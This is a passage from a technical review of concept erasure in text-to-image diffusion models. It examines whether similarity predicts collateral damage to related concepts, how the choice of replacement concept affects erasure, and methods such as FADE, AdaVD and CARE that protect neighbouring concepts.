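Similarity predicted the damage less well in the other case they examined closely. After SPARE replaced "indoor ice skating rink" with the moon, the scenes whose scores fell the most included a hockey arena, a ski slope and a boxing ring. "Waterfall cascade" and "outdoor oil refinery" were more similar to the rink than the boxing ring was, but their scores rose slightly.

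A weak overall correlation and a strong effect on the nearest few are compatible. Suppose that 99 concepts are evenly spaced in their similarity to the target, and that erasure costs the nearest five 10 points each and the others nothing. Similarity then predicts the damage perfectly, in the sense that a simple cut-off separates the damaged concepts from the rest. But if $p$ is the share of concepts that suffer, the correlation between similarity and damage is only

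$$r = \sqrt{3p(1-p)} \approx 0.38 \quad \text{for } p = 5/99.$$

A correlation measures how well a straight line fits all 99 data points, and 94 of them are at zero. If each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.22, although the nearest concept would still usually be among the five most damaged.

I-CARE's results show signs of this shape. In most of its analyses, the ordinary correlation was higher than the rank correlation, which Benitez Pereira and colleagues take to mean that a few extreme cases produced much of the effect.

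Pooling the targets weakens the correlation further, because some erasures do more harm than others at every distance. When UCE was used on dog breeds, erasing sheepdogs and cattle dogs did the most damage to the worst-hit relative, and erasing spitz and primitive types did the least. The sheepdogs may just have had closer lookalikes among the 100 breeds. This is also one of a great many comparisons across groups and damage measures, some of which would show a difference by chance.

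### When similar concepts improve

In 2.7% of cases, CLIP scores rose more for concepts that were more similar to the target by at least one of the four measures. Benitez Pereira and colleagues call this "constructive interference". The strongest example came from erasing the racing driver Michael Schumacher, after which the five most improved people included another racing driver, Rubens Barrichello, but also a swimmer and Donald Rumsfeld.

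The 2.7% rate of significant positive correlations is probably noise. At the usual 5% threshold, unrelated data would produce one in 2.5% of tests, and each erasure had four chances to produce one.

### How far to trust the numbers

The study has several flaws, some of which would hide a real link between similarity and damage. Because of a programming mistake, the images of people and scenes before and after an edit started from different random noise. This matters most for the two measures that compare pictures directly, since two pictures of the same person would differ even if the edit did no damage. The mistake affects the finding that images of more famous people were damaged more, which seems to conflict with Bui and colleagues' finding that weakly learned concepts are fragile. A main piece of evidence for the fame finding uses one of those two measures, so it can't settle the conflict.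 The mistake is much less likely to have produced the result for the 56 scenes, because extra noise would normally obscure such a pattern.

The methods also erased with different strengths. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried to match the strengths by hand for people and scenes, but MUNBa still did far more collateral damage than the other two methods. Some of its models produced only noise, so a concept's similarity to the target made no difference to the damage.

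UCE has the opposite problem because its settings protected concepts close to the target. If that protection worked, the nearest concepts would be damaged less than their similarity suggests. All 900 models also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022.

### Same similarity, different damage

A small additional experiment is more informative about prediction than the 180 correlations. Benitez Pereira and colleagues used SPARE to erase "football field" three times, changing only the retain data, the images used to preserve other concepts. The table shows the change in CLIP score for the target and nine other scenes. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 32.6 in tests by George and colleagues, so a loss of 15 points is roughly half the score.

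| Scene | Standard retain data | Only sports scenes retained | No sports scenes retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor basketball court | −13.0 | +0.1 | −15.9 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Ocean | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
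| Abbey | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Oast house | −1.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Pharmacy | +3.3 | −1.4 | +0.3 |

An indoor basketball court and a football field are equally similar in all three runs, but the basketball court lost 15.5 points when the retain data contained no sports scenes and 0.1 points when it contained only sports scenes. No measure based only on the two concepts could predict both results.

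By contrast, the unrelated scenes, such as the rainforest and the abbey, lost at most 1.4 points even when the retain data included only sports scenes. In this experiment, the scenes at risk were those similar to the erased concept, and whether they were damaged depended on the retain data.

The standard retain data presumably included the basketball and tennis courts too, since the study's rules require it to include every other concept. If so, being among 99 retained concepts protected them only a little. These results cover one target, one method and ten scenes, but the differences are too large to attribute to noise. Testing with ten different prompts instead of one left the pattern nearly unchanged, although asking for a "crowded" basketball court produced a normal one where other prompts produced a moon.

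The erasure method matters as well. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and used CLIP to check for three wild cats, with these detection rates:

| Model | Tiger | Lynx | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| ESD | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| UCE | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Receler | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The panther's score fell most under ESD, and the lynx's fell most under UCE and Receler. Any fixed measure of similarity to "cat" ranks the three animals in one order, so it can't match both patterns. Hot-air balloons and houses stayed at 1.00 throughout, so similarity did separate the concepts at risk from the safe ones.

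Erasure sometimes damages general concepts as much as related ones, or more. George and colleagues erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested related and general concepts. ESD-x fitted the common claim that related concepts suffer more, with 55% accuracy on related concepts and 77% on general ones. UCE showed the opposite pattern, with 65% on related concepts and 39% on general ones. After ten erasures in a row, distance from the targets no longer mattered for ESD-x, which scored 9% on related concepts and 8% on general ones.

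### CLIP distance and meaning

Xue and colleagues object to CLIP distance for a different reason. They argue that it is a poor way to decide which concepts belong together and should therefore be erased along with the target. In their lists for "dog", "cat" is closer to the target than 11 of the 15 terms that should be erased with "dog", including "guard dog", "mongrel" and "hound". "Wolf" and "fox" are also closer than "hound".

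Similarity depends partly on wording. Changing "cat" to "domestic cat" lowers its cosine similarity with "dog" from 0.91 to 0.82, although most people would picture the same animal either way.

CLIP does better on the full list than on the examples. Of the 225 pairings of a dog term with one of the 15 animals to be kept, it places the dog term closer to "dog" in about 85%. But its mistakes are concentrated among the nearest animals, which are the ones an eraser most needs to tell apart from dogs.

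Xue and colleagues also tested this by replacing CRCE's lists from a language model with the sampling used in an earlier method, RealEra. RealEra picks random points in a sphere around the target's CLIP embedding and treats them as closely related concepts. With this sampling, the target survived in 27% of images instead of 1%, and unseen terms that should have been erased survived in 62% instead of 26%. Random points near "dog" evidently missed many of the ways to ask for a dog. Neighbouring concepts did slightly better with the sphere (85% against 80%), perhaps only because it erased less.

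This objection doesn't settle whether CLIP distance predicts damage. A measure that places "cat" close to "dog" can be wrong about how the concepts relate in meaning, yet still correctly indicate that erasing "dog" puts "cat" at risk, if the model treats the two similarly. I-CARE's weak correlations are better evidence that CLIP text similarity predicts damage poorly, and they count against the other three measures too.

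### Distances measured inside the generator

Stable Diffusion may process two prompts quite differently even if CLIP places them close together. George and colleagues therefore measure how differently the denoiser treats the same noisy image under two prompts, $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b) = \text{average of } \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, a, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, b, t)\|^2 \text{ over shared noisy latents } z_t.$$

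They used this distance to choose both the replacements and the related concepts to retain, then repeated the procedure with CLIP similarity. After one erasure, accuracy on related concepts was 84% with their distance, 81% with CLIP, and 86% when a language model made the choices directly. After ten erasures, it was 74% with their distance and 61% with CLIP. Because the distance guided both choices, the experiment can't show how well it predicts which concepts are damaged.

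Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, try to predict which targets cause a lot of collateral damage when erased. They run 50 prompts for the target through the unedited model and record the output of a cross-attention layer halfway through denoising. The target's overlap, $\hat\kappa$, is the share of those 50 outputs that lie close to an output from a neighbouring concept, where "close" means within the typical distance between two of the target's own outputs.

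They also prove a lower limit on the damage. If an edited model draws the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for any prompt, the average shift in the layer's output for other concepts is at least

$$\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L},$$

where $\kappa$ is the true overlap and $L$ limits how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as the output shifts. One step in the proof is doubtful as a description of real models. It takes the overlapping share of the target's region to be the share of other concepts' prompts that the edit must disturb. If a target overlaps heavily with five concepts out of a thousand, the edit may disturb very few of those prompts.

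The measurements fit the prediction almost suspiciously well. The table gives results for STEREO, a method trained to withstand adversarial prompts. The third column shows how many of the neighbours listed by Wang and colleagues are kinds of the target.

| Target | Overlap | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | Neighbour accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | none clearly | 32.0 |
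| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | at least 3 of 5 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |

The more a target overlaps with its neighbours, the fewer of them survive, without exception. But the share of neighbours that are child concepts of the target also rises with overlap. All five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, Labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are dogs, so a model with "dog" erased should lose them. The 1.8% result is therefore close to a perfect erasure, though Wang and colleagues count it as severe damage.

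The castle is a fairer case, and STEREO still destroyed two-thirds of its neighbours. The trend was much weaker across five other targets tested with four methods. As overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83, average retained accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Overlap may well predict which erasures damage other concepts, but a convincing test would have to leave out the target's children, as I-CARE does.

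### What a predictor would need

A useful predictor would have to account for the edit as well as the two concepts. The football field experiment shows that this includes the retain data, and the wild cat results show that it includes the erasure method. The predictor would also have to account for how well the unedited model drew each concept, because the model had learned some, such as "oboe", only weakly.

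Benitez Pereira and colleagues suggest examining how far the weight changes that remove the target conflict with those that preserve another concept. This would account for the method, its settings and the retain data together. It resembles the quantity in the formula for a single training step that measures how much two prompts depend on the same weights. In practice, one might run the first few steps of an erasure and record how much the noise prediction changes for each concept to be kept. Nobody seems to have tested whether those early changes predict the final damage, and they may not if the erasure runs for a thousand steps.

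Any similarity-based predictor should be judged on new targets, by how many of the worst-affected concepts it identifies. A correlation over all concept pairs mostly measures how well it ranks concepts that the erasure barely affects. For targets with child concepts, the predictor would also need a category tree to distinguish collateral damage from successful erasure.

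## How the choice of replacement concept changes the damage

After "English springer" is erased, the prompt still produces an image, so something has to replace the target. The replacement could be another spaniel, a generic dog, or whatever the model generates for an empty prompt. A distant replacement usually removes the target but does more damage to its siblings than a close one, which tends to spare them but may leave the target or its synonyms in place.

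### Seven replacements for the same target

Bui and colleagues used NetFive, their set of 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, to test how the choice of replacement concept changes the damage. In each group they erased one concept seven times, changing only the replacement: a synonym, two close relatives, the parent, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

| Replacement | Effect on the target | Effect on its relatives |
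|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Least erased | Smallest losses |
| Close relative, such as Clumber spaniel for English springer | Erased | Smallest losses among the replacements that work |
| Parent, such as "dog" for English springer | Mostly erased | Moderate losses |
| Unrelated concept | Erased | Large losses |
| Empty prompt | Erased | About the same as for an unrelated concept |

The pattern was the same in all five groups and on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Bui and colleagues compare the model's concepts to points on a spiderweb. Replacing one concept with another pulls two points together, and a longer pull disturbs more of the web. In the linear calculation for cross-attention edits, a nearer replacement also gives a smaller change.

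The parent therefore ranks in the middle, although most people would choose it first. The paper shows most of the drops in a heat map and gives numbers in the text only for three parent replacements: 83% for "garbage truck" replaced by "truck", 91% for "French horn" replaced by "musical instrument horn", and 78% for "cassette player" replaced by "audio device". The paper calls these slightly weaker erasures, so the numbers are presumably drops in the target's detection rate. If so, the target still appeared in roughly 9% to 19% of images. Some of that is expected, since a model prompted for a truck will sometimes generate a garbage truck.

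The scoring probably favours close relatives, because the paper's figures for this test use only the lenient top-five rule. If an edit pushes the English setter part of the way towards a Clumber spaniel, the result is still a spaniel-like dog, and "English setter" may well stay in the top five. The same push towards an empty prompt could remove the dog altogether. The ranking is plausible, but the advantage for siblings might be smaller under the strict first-guess rule.

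NetFive contains no parent classes, so the test can't show how the choice of replacement affects the prompt "dog".

### Adaptive Guided Erasure

Choosing a good sibling by hand is slow when there are many targets. Bui and colleagues therefore built Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for the replacement while it edits the model. With $c_e$ for the target, $c_r$ for the replacement and $V$ for a vocabulary of candidates, the objective is

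$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_r \in V} \; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\|^2 .$$

The edit to the weights makes this sum smaller, and the search for a replacement makes it larger. Each term therefore has two effects:

- Lowering the left-hand term makes the model respond to the target as it used to respond to the replacement. Raising it steers the search away from synonyms, because a synonym already produces nearly the same prediction as the target.
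- Lowering the right-hand term keeps the replacement itself unchanged. Raising it steers the search towards whichever concept the edit has disturbed most, which is usually a close relative.

A search through separate words has no gradient to follow, so AGE uses a weighted mixture of their embeddings. The weights pass through a Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to each weight and turns the results into proportions. A low temperature setting (0.1) lets a few words dominate the mixture. The procedure is:

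1. For each target, list the 100 vocabulary entries with the most similar text embeddings and give them equal weights.
2. Pick a target and take one small step that changes its mixture to raise the objective.
3. Take one step that changes the model's weights to lower the objective.
4. Save the mixture for that target and repeat from step 2, for 1,000 steps in total.

The shortlist of 100 matters because it limits how distant the chosen concept can be. Before the first edit, the right-hand term is zero, so only the left-hand term guides the search, and it favours distant concepts.

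When Bui and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes together, AGE removed them from 95.7% of images and kept the other five classes in 95.6%, close to the unedited model's 97.6%. UCE, ESD, Concept Ablation and MACE kept those other classes in between 50% and 73% of images. The group's earlier method, adversarial preservation, kept them in 79.9%. It searches for a vulnerable concept to protect but uses a generic replacement, so choosing the replacement adaptively probably accounts for much of AGE's gain.

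A user who knows which concepts to keep may not need the search. The slides *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Bui, 2025) also list a version of UCE that apparently had the five kept classes on its preservation list. It erased the targets completely and kept 96.0% of the others. When only the first guess counted, however, it kept 62.1%, compared with 73.6% for AGE.

Imagenette's classes have little in common, so the test on siblings is the harder one, in which Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive concepts and checked 25 related ones. These are averages over the five groups, in per cent:

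| Method and vocabulary | Erased concepts still detected | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 21.7 | 61.2 |
| AGE, ImageNet classes | 34.4 | 88.0 |
| AGE, 3,000 common English words | 19.8 | 65.6 |
| AGE, hand-picked related words | 31.4 | 91.1 |

When AGE chose replacements from common English words, it did little better than ESD. With the other two vocabularies, it preserved far more related concepts but erased the targets less completely. The results for musical instruments are the best evidence that weaker erasure does not fully explain the better preservation. With the hand-picked words, the erased instruments still appeared in 16% of images, compared with 11% for ESD, but related concepts appeared in 85%, compared with 33%.

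A vocabulary can also contain words that are too close to the target. In another test, ChatGPT listed 100 things that resemble each target, and the search replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". The edited model kept 96.5% of the other classes, but the classifier still found the targets in 58% of the images. The classifier also labeled every "chapel" picture from the unedited model as a church, so some of that 58% may show the replacement AGE chose.

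Bui and colleagues also prompted the edited models with synonyms for the erased classes. The target still appeared in 38% of AGE's images, compared with 15% for MACE and 1% for UCE. A small edit seems both to preserve sibling concepts and to let synonyms still produce the erased class.

### SELECT

AGE combines the search for a replacement with the edit. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the replacement beforehand, so existing erasure methods can use it. It looks for a "sibling exclusive concept", which has the same parent as the target but different defining features. A poodle qualifies as a replacement for a corgi, but "Pembroke corgi" doesn't.

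They first compared five types of replacement on ten targets, including a corgi, a knife and the Eiffel Tower, using the same erasure method and settings throughout. The table shows how far the average scores fell.

| Type of replacement | Examples for "corgi" | Fall in the target's score (%) | Fall in nearby concepts' scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps the target | Welsh corgi, Pembroke corgi | 4.2 | 1.4 |
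| Looks similar | dachshund, shiba inu | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Generic or empty | dog, empty prompt | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| Sibling exclusive | poodle, beagle, pug | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Unrelated | banana, airplane | 25.3 | 4.5 |

The drops look small because the object scores appear to be CLIP similarities, which never get close to zero. In a later test, the CLIP score for "cat" fell by only 24% even though the share of images recognised as cats fell from 100% to zero.

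As in NetFive, unrelated replacements did the most damage to nearby concepts, but they also erased the target most strongly. For each point the target lost, nearby concepts lost 0.15 points when the replacement was a sibling, 0.18 when it was unrelated and 0.20 when it was generic or empty. Siblings still did the least damage by this measure, but their advantage was much smaller than in the raw damage. The linear calculation predicts a similar result, because in it the replacement changes only the size of the overall shift. A fairer test would adjust every edit until the target was equally hard to detect. The comparison here also averages the parent with the empty prompt, so it doesn't rank the parent separately.

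SELECT chooses a replacement in four steps:

1. A language model lists siblings of the target that exclude its defining features.
2. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, estimates how strongly each candidate $a$ brings to mind words associated with the target $c$. For blood, these might be "red", "wound" and "stain". If $S$ is the average probability of those words, the score is $U = S(a)/S(c)$, and SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.
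3. SELECT substitutes each remaining candidate into prompts written for the target and measures how natural the new sentence is. It uses perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable, and averages the ratio of the old prompt's perplexity to the new one's. The candidate with the highest average becomes the replacement.
4. The best of the other siblings go on the list of concepts to preserve.

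None of these steps checks what the candidates look like. For "corgi", SELECT chose the dachshund. Zhang and colleagues had classed the dachshund as a lookalike in their own experiment, where replacing a concept with a lookalike erased it less well than replacing it with an exclusive sibling. SELECT also replaced "cat" with "dog", "dog" with "cat", and "banana" with "avocado".

Zhang and colleagues then erased nine objects with SPEED, a closed-form method, and compared SELECT with two fixed replacements (average percentages):

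| Replacement | Target still detected | Synonyms still detected | Nearby concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 |
| "Ground" | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 |
| Chosen by SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 |

SELECT greatly improved the erasure but preserved nearby concepts only about a point better. That gain may not come from the replacement, because SELECT's run preserved nearby concepts while the other two runs preserved random ones. A replacement's effect also depends on the erasure method. The empty prompt removed the English springer completely when Bui and colleagues fine-tuned the denoiser, but here it failed to remove nearly half of the targets.

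Sun and colleagues likewise replace each target with a noticeably different concept from the same category, and report that this erases the target more effectively than random or empty replacements do. That result, too, is mainly about erasing the target rather than preserving its siblings.

### The case for a generic replacement

Other recent work still uses the parent concept as the replacement. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, by Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), argues that no replacement is objectively right. Barack Obama could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the user wants the result to be. The method therefore lets the user choose, and the experiments use broad terms such as "person" for a celebrity, "laptop" for a MacBook and "cat" for Grumpy Cat.

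Unlike most methods, Push–Pull doesn't try to make the target identical to its replacement. It changes the key and value matrices in cross-attention and stops once the target has moved far enough. Let $c$ be the target's embedding, $g$ the generic concept's, and $W$ and $W'$ a matrix before and after the edit. The two main losses are

$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\bigl[0,\; \cos(W'c, Wc) - m_{\text{push}}\bigr], \qquad L_{\text{pull}} = \max\Bigl[0,\; m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(W'c, Wg)}{\cos(Wc, Wg)}\Bigr].$$

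The push loss falls to zero once the target's new output is sufficiently unlike its old one. The pull loss is zero as long as the target keeps at least 40% of its original similarity to the generic concept, a threshold chosen by Chatthee and colleagues. If Obama's original similarity to "person" was 0.5, the pull loss is zero while that similarity stays at or above 0.2. Two other losses keep the generic concept's output and the unprompted images stable.

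They tested preservation on 50 other celebrities and 50 other artists' styles, none of which the method had used in training. In their plots for celebrities, styles and branded characters or products, no competing method both erased more and preserved more. On FLUX, the method left the three targets in 1% of images, compared with 33% for UCE and none for ESD. Images of concepts meant to be kept changed by a distance of 240, compared with 268 for UCE and 1,512 for ESD.

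These results show that a generic replacement can work well if the edit stops early. Chatthee and colleagues never ran their method with a sibling replacement, so we can't tell from these results whether a generic one is better.

One of their measurements may explain why the parent did only moderately well in NetFive. In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, 80 everyday object classes had an average similarity of 0.61 to a generic or related term and 0.51 to a randomly chosen object. For 50 celebrities, the figures were 0.48 and 0.37. Inside the model, a parent's name may be hardly closer to the target than an unrelated word, even though the parent is only one step away in a category tree, so the edit needed to reach it isn't small.

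*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) also prefers the parent, and uses a clearly different concept of the same category only when no obvious parent exists. *GRACE* (2026) computes its replacement instead of naming one. It takes the embedding $e_c$ of the whole prompt, subtracts the part along the target's embedding $e_s$, and trains the model towards the rest, $e_c - (e_c^\top e_s)\,e_s$, rescaled to length 1. For "a corgi on a beach", this should keep the beach but may also remove much of what corgis share with other dogs. If the prompt is just the target's name, the subtraction leaves nothing.

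### A convincing picture of the wrong breed

Replacing a concept with a sibling can mislead users in a way that none of these preservation scores measure. Someone who asks the edited model for an English springer gets a good picture of a Clumber spaniel, with no sign that anything is missing. If they don't know the breeds, they could put the picture in a guide to dogs under the wrong name. A blank or generic picture would at least make the gap visible.

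SELECT creates a new problem when it erases celebrities, because it replaces each one with another real person, often Lupita Nyong'o and sometimes Denzel Washington or Keanu Reeves. If the edit works as intended, prompts for someone who wanted to be removed produce the face of someone who never agreed to replace them. The benefit also depended on the erasure method. With SPEED, SELECT reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7% and barely changed recognition of the others. With MACE, recognition fell from 2.5% to 1.6% for the erased celebrities but also from 79.0% to 76.9% for the others, so the combined score was slightly worse than with "a person" as the replacement.

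None of these studies reports how often the edited model draws the replacement when asked for the target, or whether users notice. Bui and colleagues check only whether the target is absent. Zhang and colleagues do the same, although their example images include a recognisable dog of another breed.

A classifier that confuses siblings can misjudge an erasure that replaces one sibling with another, in either direction. Under the top-five rule, most Welsh springers count as English springers, so a perfect swap from English to Welsh would look like a failure. Under the first-guess rule, if the classifier labels a surviving English springer as a Clumber spaniel, the erasure is wrongly counted as a success.

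A researcher could prompt the edited model for an English springer and the unedited model for a Clumber spaniel, then compare the classifier's counts for every label, not just the target's. Similar counts would suggest that the swap is complete, while more "English springer" labels for the edited model's images would suggest that some of the target remains. The classifier's usual confusions would affect both sets of images alike. People who know the breeds could also check a sample, since a classifier that can't tell the two apart would give similar counts whether or not the swap had worked.

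## Methods that protect related concepts

Some erasure methods protect related concepts directly, whatever replacement they use, and can cut the damage to siblings to a few percentage points. But some of the best scores cover only concepts the method protected by name, and others probably come from prompts the edit did not affect.

One approach trains the model to keep its original responses to concepts related to the target. Another tries to remove only what distinguishes the target from those concepts. A third erases whole families of sibling concepts together while protecting their parent.

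### FADE: holding the neighbours in place

FADE, a method by Thakral and colleagues, first compares CLIP features of generated images to pick the target's five neighbours from a pool of classes, such as the breeds in the Stanford Dogs collection. It then freezes the original weights and trains small LoRA matrices with three losses.

Let $\epsilon(x)$ be the unedited model's noise prediction for concept $x$ and $\epsilon'(x)$ the edited model's. Let $e$ be the target, $N$ the five neighbours and $\varnothing$ a neutral prompt.

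- The **erasing loss** compares the edited model's prediction for the target with two things, the old predictions for the neighbours and the old prediction for the target itself:
$$L_{\text{er}} = \max\Bigl[0,\; \underset{a \in N}{\text{avg}}\,\|\epsilon'(e) - \epsilon(a)\|^2 - \|\epsilon'(e) - \epsilon(e)\|^2 + \delta\Bigr].$$
It falls to zero once the target's new prediction is closer to the neighbours than to its old self, by the margin $\delta$.
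- The **guidance loss**, $\|\epsilon'(e) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\|^2$, pulls the target towards the neutral prompt.
- The **adjacency loss**, the average of $\|\epsilon'(a) - \epsilon(a)\|^2$ over the neighbours, penalises any change to them.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses, with default weights of 3, 50 and 1,000. The adjacency loss is the protective term of the general erasure objective, where the list $K$ contains the five neighbours. The erasing loss also uses the neighbours as a kind of replacement for the erased concept.

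FADE removed the Welsh springer spaniel from 99.6% of images and kept its neighbours in 92.6%, compared with 95.5% before the edit. Average neighbour accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1% over eight of the nine targets, excluding the barn swallow because its baseline probably contains a misprint. Older methods that erased as thoroughly kept fewer than half of the neighbours.

For dogs, the remaining damage was mainly to the closest breed. Erasing the Welsh springer lowered the Brittany spaniel's score from 95% to 82%, while the other four neighbours' scores changed by a point or less. Erasing the Pomeranian lowered the Pekinese's score by 14 points.

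Thakral and colleagues also trained FADE without some of its losses, again on the Welsh springer:

| Losses used | Target gone (%) | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.6 | 92.6 |
| Erasing and guidance | 25.4 | 80.2 |
| Guidance and adjacency | 28.0 | 95.1 |
| Erasing and adjacency | 100 | 76.1 |
| Guidance only | 31.8 | 78.2 |
| Erasing only | 43.6 | 90.4 |

Adding the adjacency loss to the guidance loss raised neighbour accuracy from 78.2% to 95.1%, as intended, but adding it to the erasing loss lowered neighbour accuracy from 90.4% to 76.1%. Removing it from the full method lowered preservation by 12 points and erasure by 74, which is odd for a term that only constrains neighbours. Thakral and colleagues probably tuned the weights for all three losses together, so that removing one unbalances the rest. These results cover only one target, which is too few to show what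 each loss does.

The scores above all come from neighbours that FADE had trained on. A further test covered the 100 classes nearest to each target, 95 of which were not used in training. Accuracy stayed above 75% for all of them, and among the ten nearest it rose as similarity to the target fell. This is encouraging because, in the football field experiment, erasure ruined basketball courts when they were missing from the retain data. But the unedited model often scores above 95%, so a class could lose about 20 points and still stay above 75%. The test also did not include a version of FADE without the adjacency loss, so the distant breeds may have survived only because they were distant from the target.

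The user has to supply the pool of classes. If it contains no close siblings, FADE protects the closest classes it does contain. Thakral and colleagues support their choice of neighbours with a proof that, under certain assumptions, classifying images by their nearest neighbours approaches the best possible classifier. The proof concerns classification, so it doesn't show that the most similar classes are the ones an edit will damage.

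Evaluations differ on whether this protection weakens the erasure. In the user study, people recognised the right neighbour in 70% of FADE's images, the best result of any method, but its erasure score of 52% was well below ESD's 73% and Receler's 87%. Adversarial prompts also brought back the erased dog breeds in 21% of images, though they recovered few of the flowers and birds.

Mapping an erased concept to a sibling is not enough to protect its other neighbours. When Thakral and colleagues used Concept Ablation to replace "Welsh springer" with "English springer" instead of "dog", the method erased the Welsh springer more fully, but neighbour accuracy fell from 66.7% to 61.4%.

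### AdaVD and CARE: finding what belongs to the target alone

AdaVD, by Wang and colleagues, edits the value vectors in cross-attention during image generation. These vectors carry what each word contributes to the image.

1. The text encoder processes the target's name. AdaVD takes the vector for the last word, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh", and copies it into every position except the start marker. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so this vector also carries information about the earlier words.
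2. Each cross-attention layer turns the copied vector into a target value $t$, and each vector in the user's prompt into a value $v$.
3. AdaVD subtracts some of the component of $v$ that lies along $t$:
$$v' = v - g\,\frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\,t, \qquad g = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-p\,[\cos(t,v) - \tau]}}.$$

The factor $g$ sets the strength of the subtraction. It rises towards $s$ as the prompt's value becomes more similar to the target's, and reaches $s/2$ when the similarity is $\tau$. The parameter $p$ determines how sharply $g$ rises.

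AdaVD needs no list of neighbours, so only $g$ protects a sibling. To spare the sibling, $\tau$ has to lie between the sibling's similarity to the target and the target's similarity to itself. That gap may be narrow for dog breeds, especially when their names end in the same word, as "Welsh springer spaniel" and "cocker spaniel" do, because AdaVD takes its target vector from the last word.

AdaVD erases several targets by removing everything in the space that their vectors span. Wang and colleagues assume that the targets differ in meaning, but ten spaniel breeds would be close in meaning. In the right-angle geometry described earlier, where siblings have a cosine of 0.8, erasing one breed at full strength removes 80% of the parent's squared length, and erasing ten removes 98%.

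Upman and colleagues designed CARE to fix this. It keeps AdaVD's procedure, including $g$, but replaces the direction $t$ with one that avoids what the target shares with other concepts. The user picks a few concepts to protect, called anchors, and CARE records their value vectors as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $M$ anchors, the new direction is

$$d = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\Bigr)^{-1} t.$$

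The matrix in brackets is large along directions the anchors share, so its inverse shrinks those parts of $t$. When $\gamma$ is very large, the anchors have almost no effect and CARE reduces to AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes the part of $t$ orthogonal to all the anchors, and the edit leaves the anchors unchanged.

The same geometry shows how much this could help. Suppose the anchors are six sibling breeds and $\gamma$ is 0.2. At full strength, each concept loses this share of its squared length:

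| Method | Parent | Sibling used as an anchor | Other sibling | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 80% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| CARE | 2% | 1% | 2% | 31% |

A sibling missing from the list is protected almost as well as one on it, because six breeds are enough to identify what the family shares. The target loses only 31%, but most of what remains is the "spaniel" part, which someone erasing a single breed would want to keep.

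Anchors closely related to the target worked worse than the default ones when Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee and used Tom Cruise to check for damage. With the default anchors, which they describe as "blind" and disjoint, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee fell from about 31 to 17.2, and the FID for Tom Cruise was 6.5. With related anchors, the scores were 22.9 and 10.0, so CARE erased less and did more damage. Upman and colleagues say the erasure was weaker because anchors too close to the target protect it. That doesn't explain the extra damage, and the test involved only one target and one other person.

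CARE's results depend heavily on $\gamma$. At 0.1, CARE hardly erased Bruce Lee, whose score was still 30. At 0.2, his score fell to 17.2, slightly below AdaVD's 19.0, and Tom Cruise changed only about half as much as under AdaVD. Protection and erasure can therefore improve together. Erasing related targets together was harder. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey at once, Mickey's CLIP score fell only from 26.6 to 22.6, compared with 19.9 under AdaVD.

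CARE had lower FID scores in the Snoopy test, but erasing Snoopy with CARE also reduced the CLIP score for Spongebob from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it unchanged. This drop is large, since even erasing Spongebob himself with AdaVD lowered the score only to 20.3. The 22.7 may be a mistake, because CARE left Spongebob at 27.2 after erasing Snoopy and Mickey together. If it is correct, CARE damaged a sibling concept even though its FID indicates almost no change.

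Upman and colleagues tested cartoon characters, artists and celebrities. They didn't test breeds or flowers, where the gap between target and sibling is narrowest.

### Rotating the weights

Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), the method of Sun and colleagues, changes the weights permanently. Where UCE adds a correction to a cross-attention matrix $W$, OCE multiplies $W$ by a rotation $P$, which preserves the length of every output vector and the angle between any two. For a single target $c$ with replacement $c^*$, it looks for the $P$ that minimises

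$$\|PWc - Wc^*\|^2 + \sum_{j}\|PWc_j - Wc_j\|^2,$$

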